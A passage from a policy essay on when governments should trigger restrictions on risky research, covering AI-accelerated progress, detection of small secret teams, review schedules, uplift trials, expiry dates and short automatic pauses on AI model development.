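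In the same essay, Amodei asked for laws that would block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety improved too. Such laws would restore something like the old trigger, but would also bind competitors.

### Faster work and smaller teams

AI shortens the time between a warning sign and the result it warns of. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, ABC News reports. Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. At double the pace, models improve as much in the six months between reports as they did in a year before.

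The remedy is to choose a trigger followed by work that AI can't speed up much, such as the apple breeders' five-year orchard test. A trigger followed mainly by calculation gives far less dependable notice. Officials should also check periodically that the work they are relying on is still slow.

AI may also let smaller teams do the work, which would make warning signs harder to see. Large projects need grants, buildings and many employees, any of whom might talk. Suppose each person on a secret project has a 2% chance each year of revealing it. With 50 people working for four years, the chance that someone reveals it is about 98%. With five people working for two years, it is about 18%.

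Such a team would still leave traces. It might rent time in a robotic laboratory, order synthetic DNA and use an AI company's models, and each supplier would have records. George Church's suggestion that governments track what laboratories buy and make would therefore become more useful. A government could base triggers on suppliers' records instead of published papers, provided suppliers had to report unusual work. A team that owned its equipment and ran its own AI models would be much harder to notice.

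### Combining triggers with dates

Because warning signs can fail and forecasts can be wrong, a government might use both. It could set a date for starting a restriction, then make the date earlier if a trigger is met or if a scheduled new estimate of the time left is shorter.

The schedule for new estimates should depend on how much the pace might rise. Let *T* be the time left at today's pace. If the pace could jump to *s* times today's immediately after one review, officials can safely wait until the next review for at most

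*T* / *s* − *L* years.

If a danger is 20 years away at the current pace of research and a restriction takes six years to put in place, a government can wait four years before starting work on it if the pace might double, but only eight months if it might triple. Reviewing the US policy at least every four years, as it requires, would be just often enough in the first case and far too infrequent in the second.

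Published forecasts can fill the gaps between reviews, but the question must be worded carefully. Forecasters who expect a restriction to work will lower their estimate of the danger, and a government using that estimate as a trigger would then see no reason to restrict. The question should therefore be when the result would arrive if nobody restricted the research. Officials also need many forecasters whose past forecasts have been scored, which the RAND Forecasting Initiative's questions on mirror biology seem to have lacked.

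Repeated trials with current AI models would give more direct evidence. A government could decide in advance to tighten its rules if beginners with AI do much better than those without. But a single small trial could easily miss such a difference. The 2025 trial with beginners had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on its core tasks. Four such trials over two years would have about an 83% chance of detecting that effect at least once. If each trial also had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 19%. Combining the results would reduce both missed effects and false alarms, but it would mix newer models with older ones.

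Expiry dates could keep restrictions prompted by a mistaken alarm from becoming permanent, but legislators often renew restrictions that are due to lapse. In 1996, the US Congress barred federal funding for research that destroys human embryos. The ban lasts only as long as each year's budget, but Congress kept renewing it for decades. In 2005, Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops, and parliament has extended it repeatedly. Expiry dates are more likely to prompt a real decision if the law also names the evidence that would justify renewal.

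A short, automatic pause could make false alarms cheaper. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei proposes companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one, and that Anthropic will try a 14-day version. For the coatings, a 90-day pause would begin as soon as the trigger was met and lapse unless officials confirmed the danger. A false alarm would cost about $0.7 billion, compared with $3 billion for every year of a full restriction. But a government needs legal power to order such a pause, and a lasting restriction must be ready when the 90 days run out. If that preparation takes six years, officials have to begin long before they see any warning sign.
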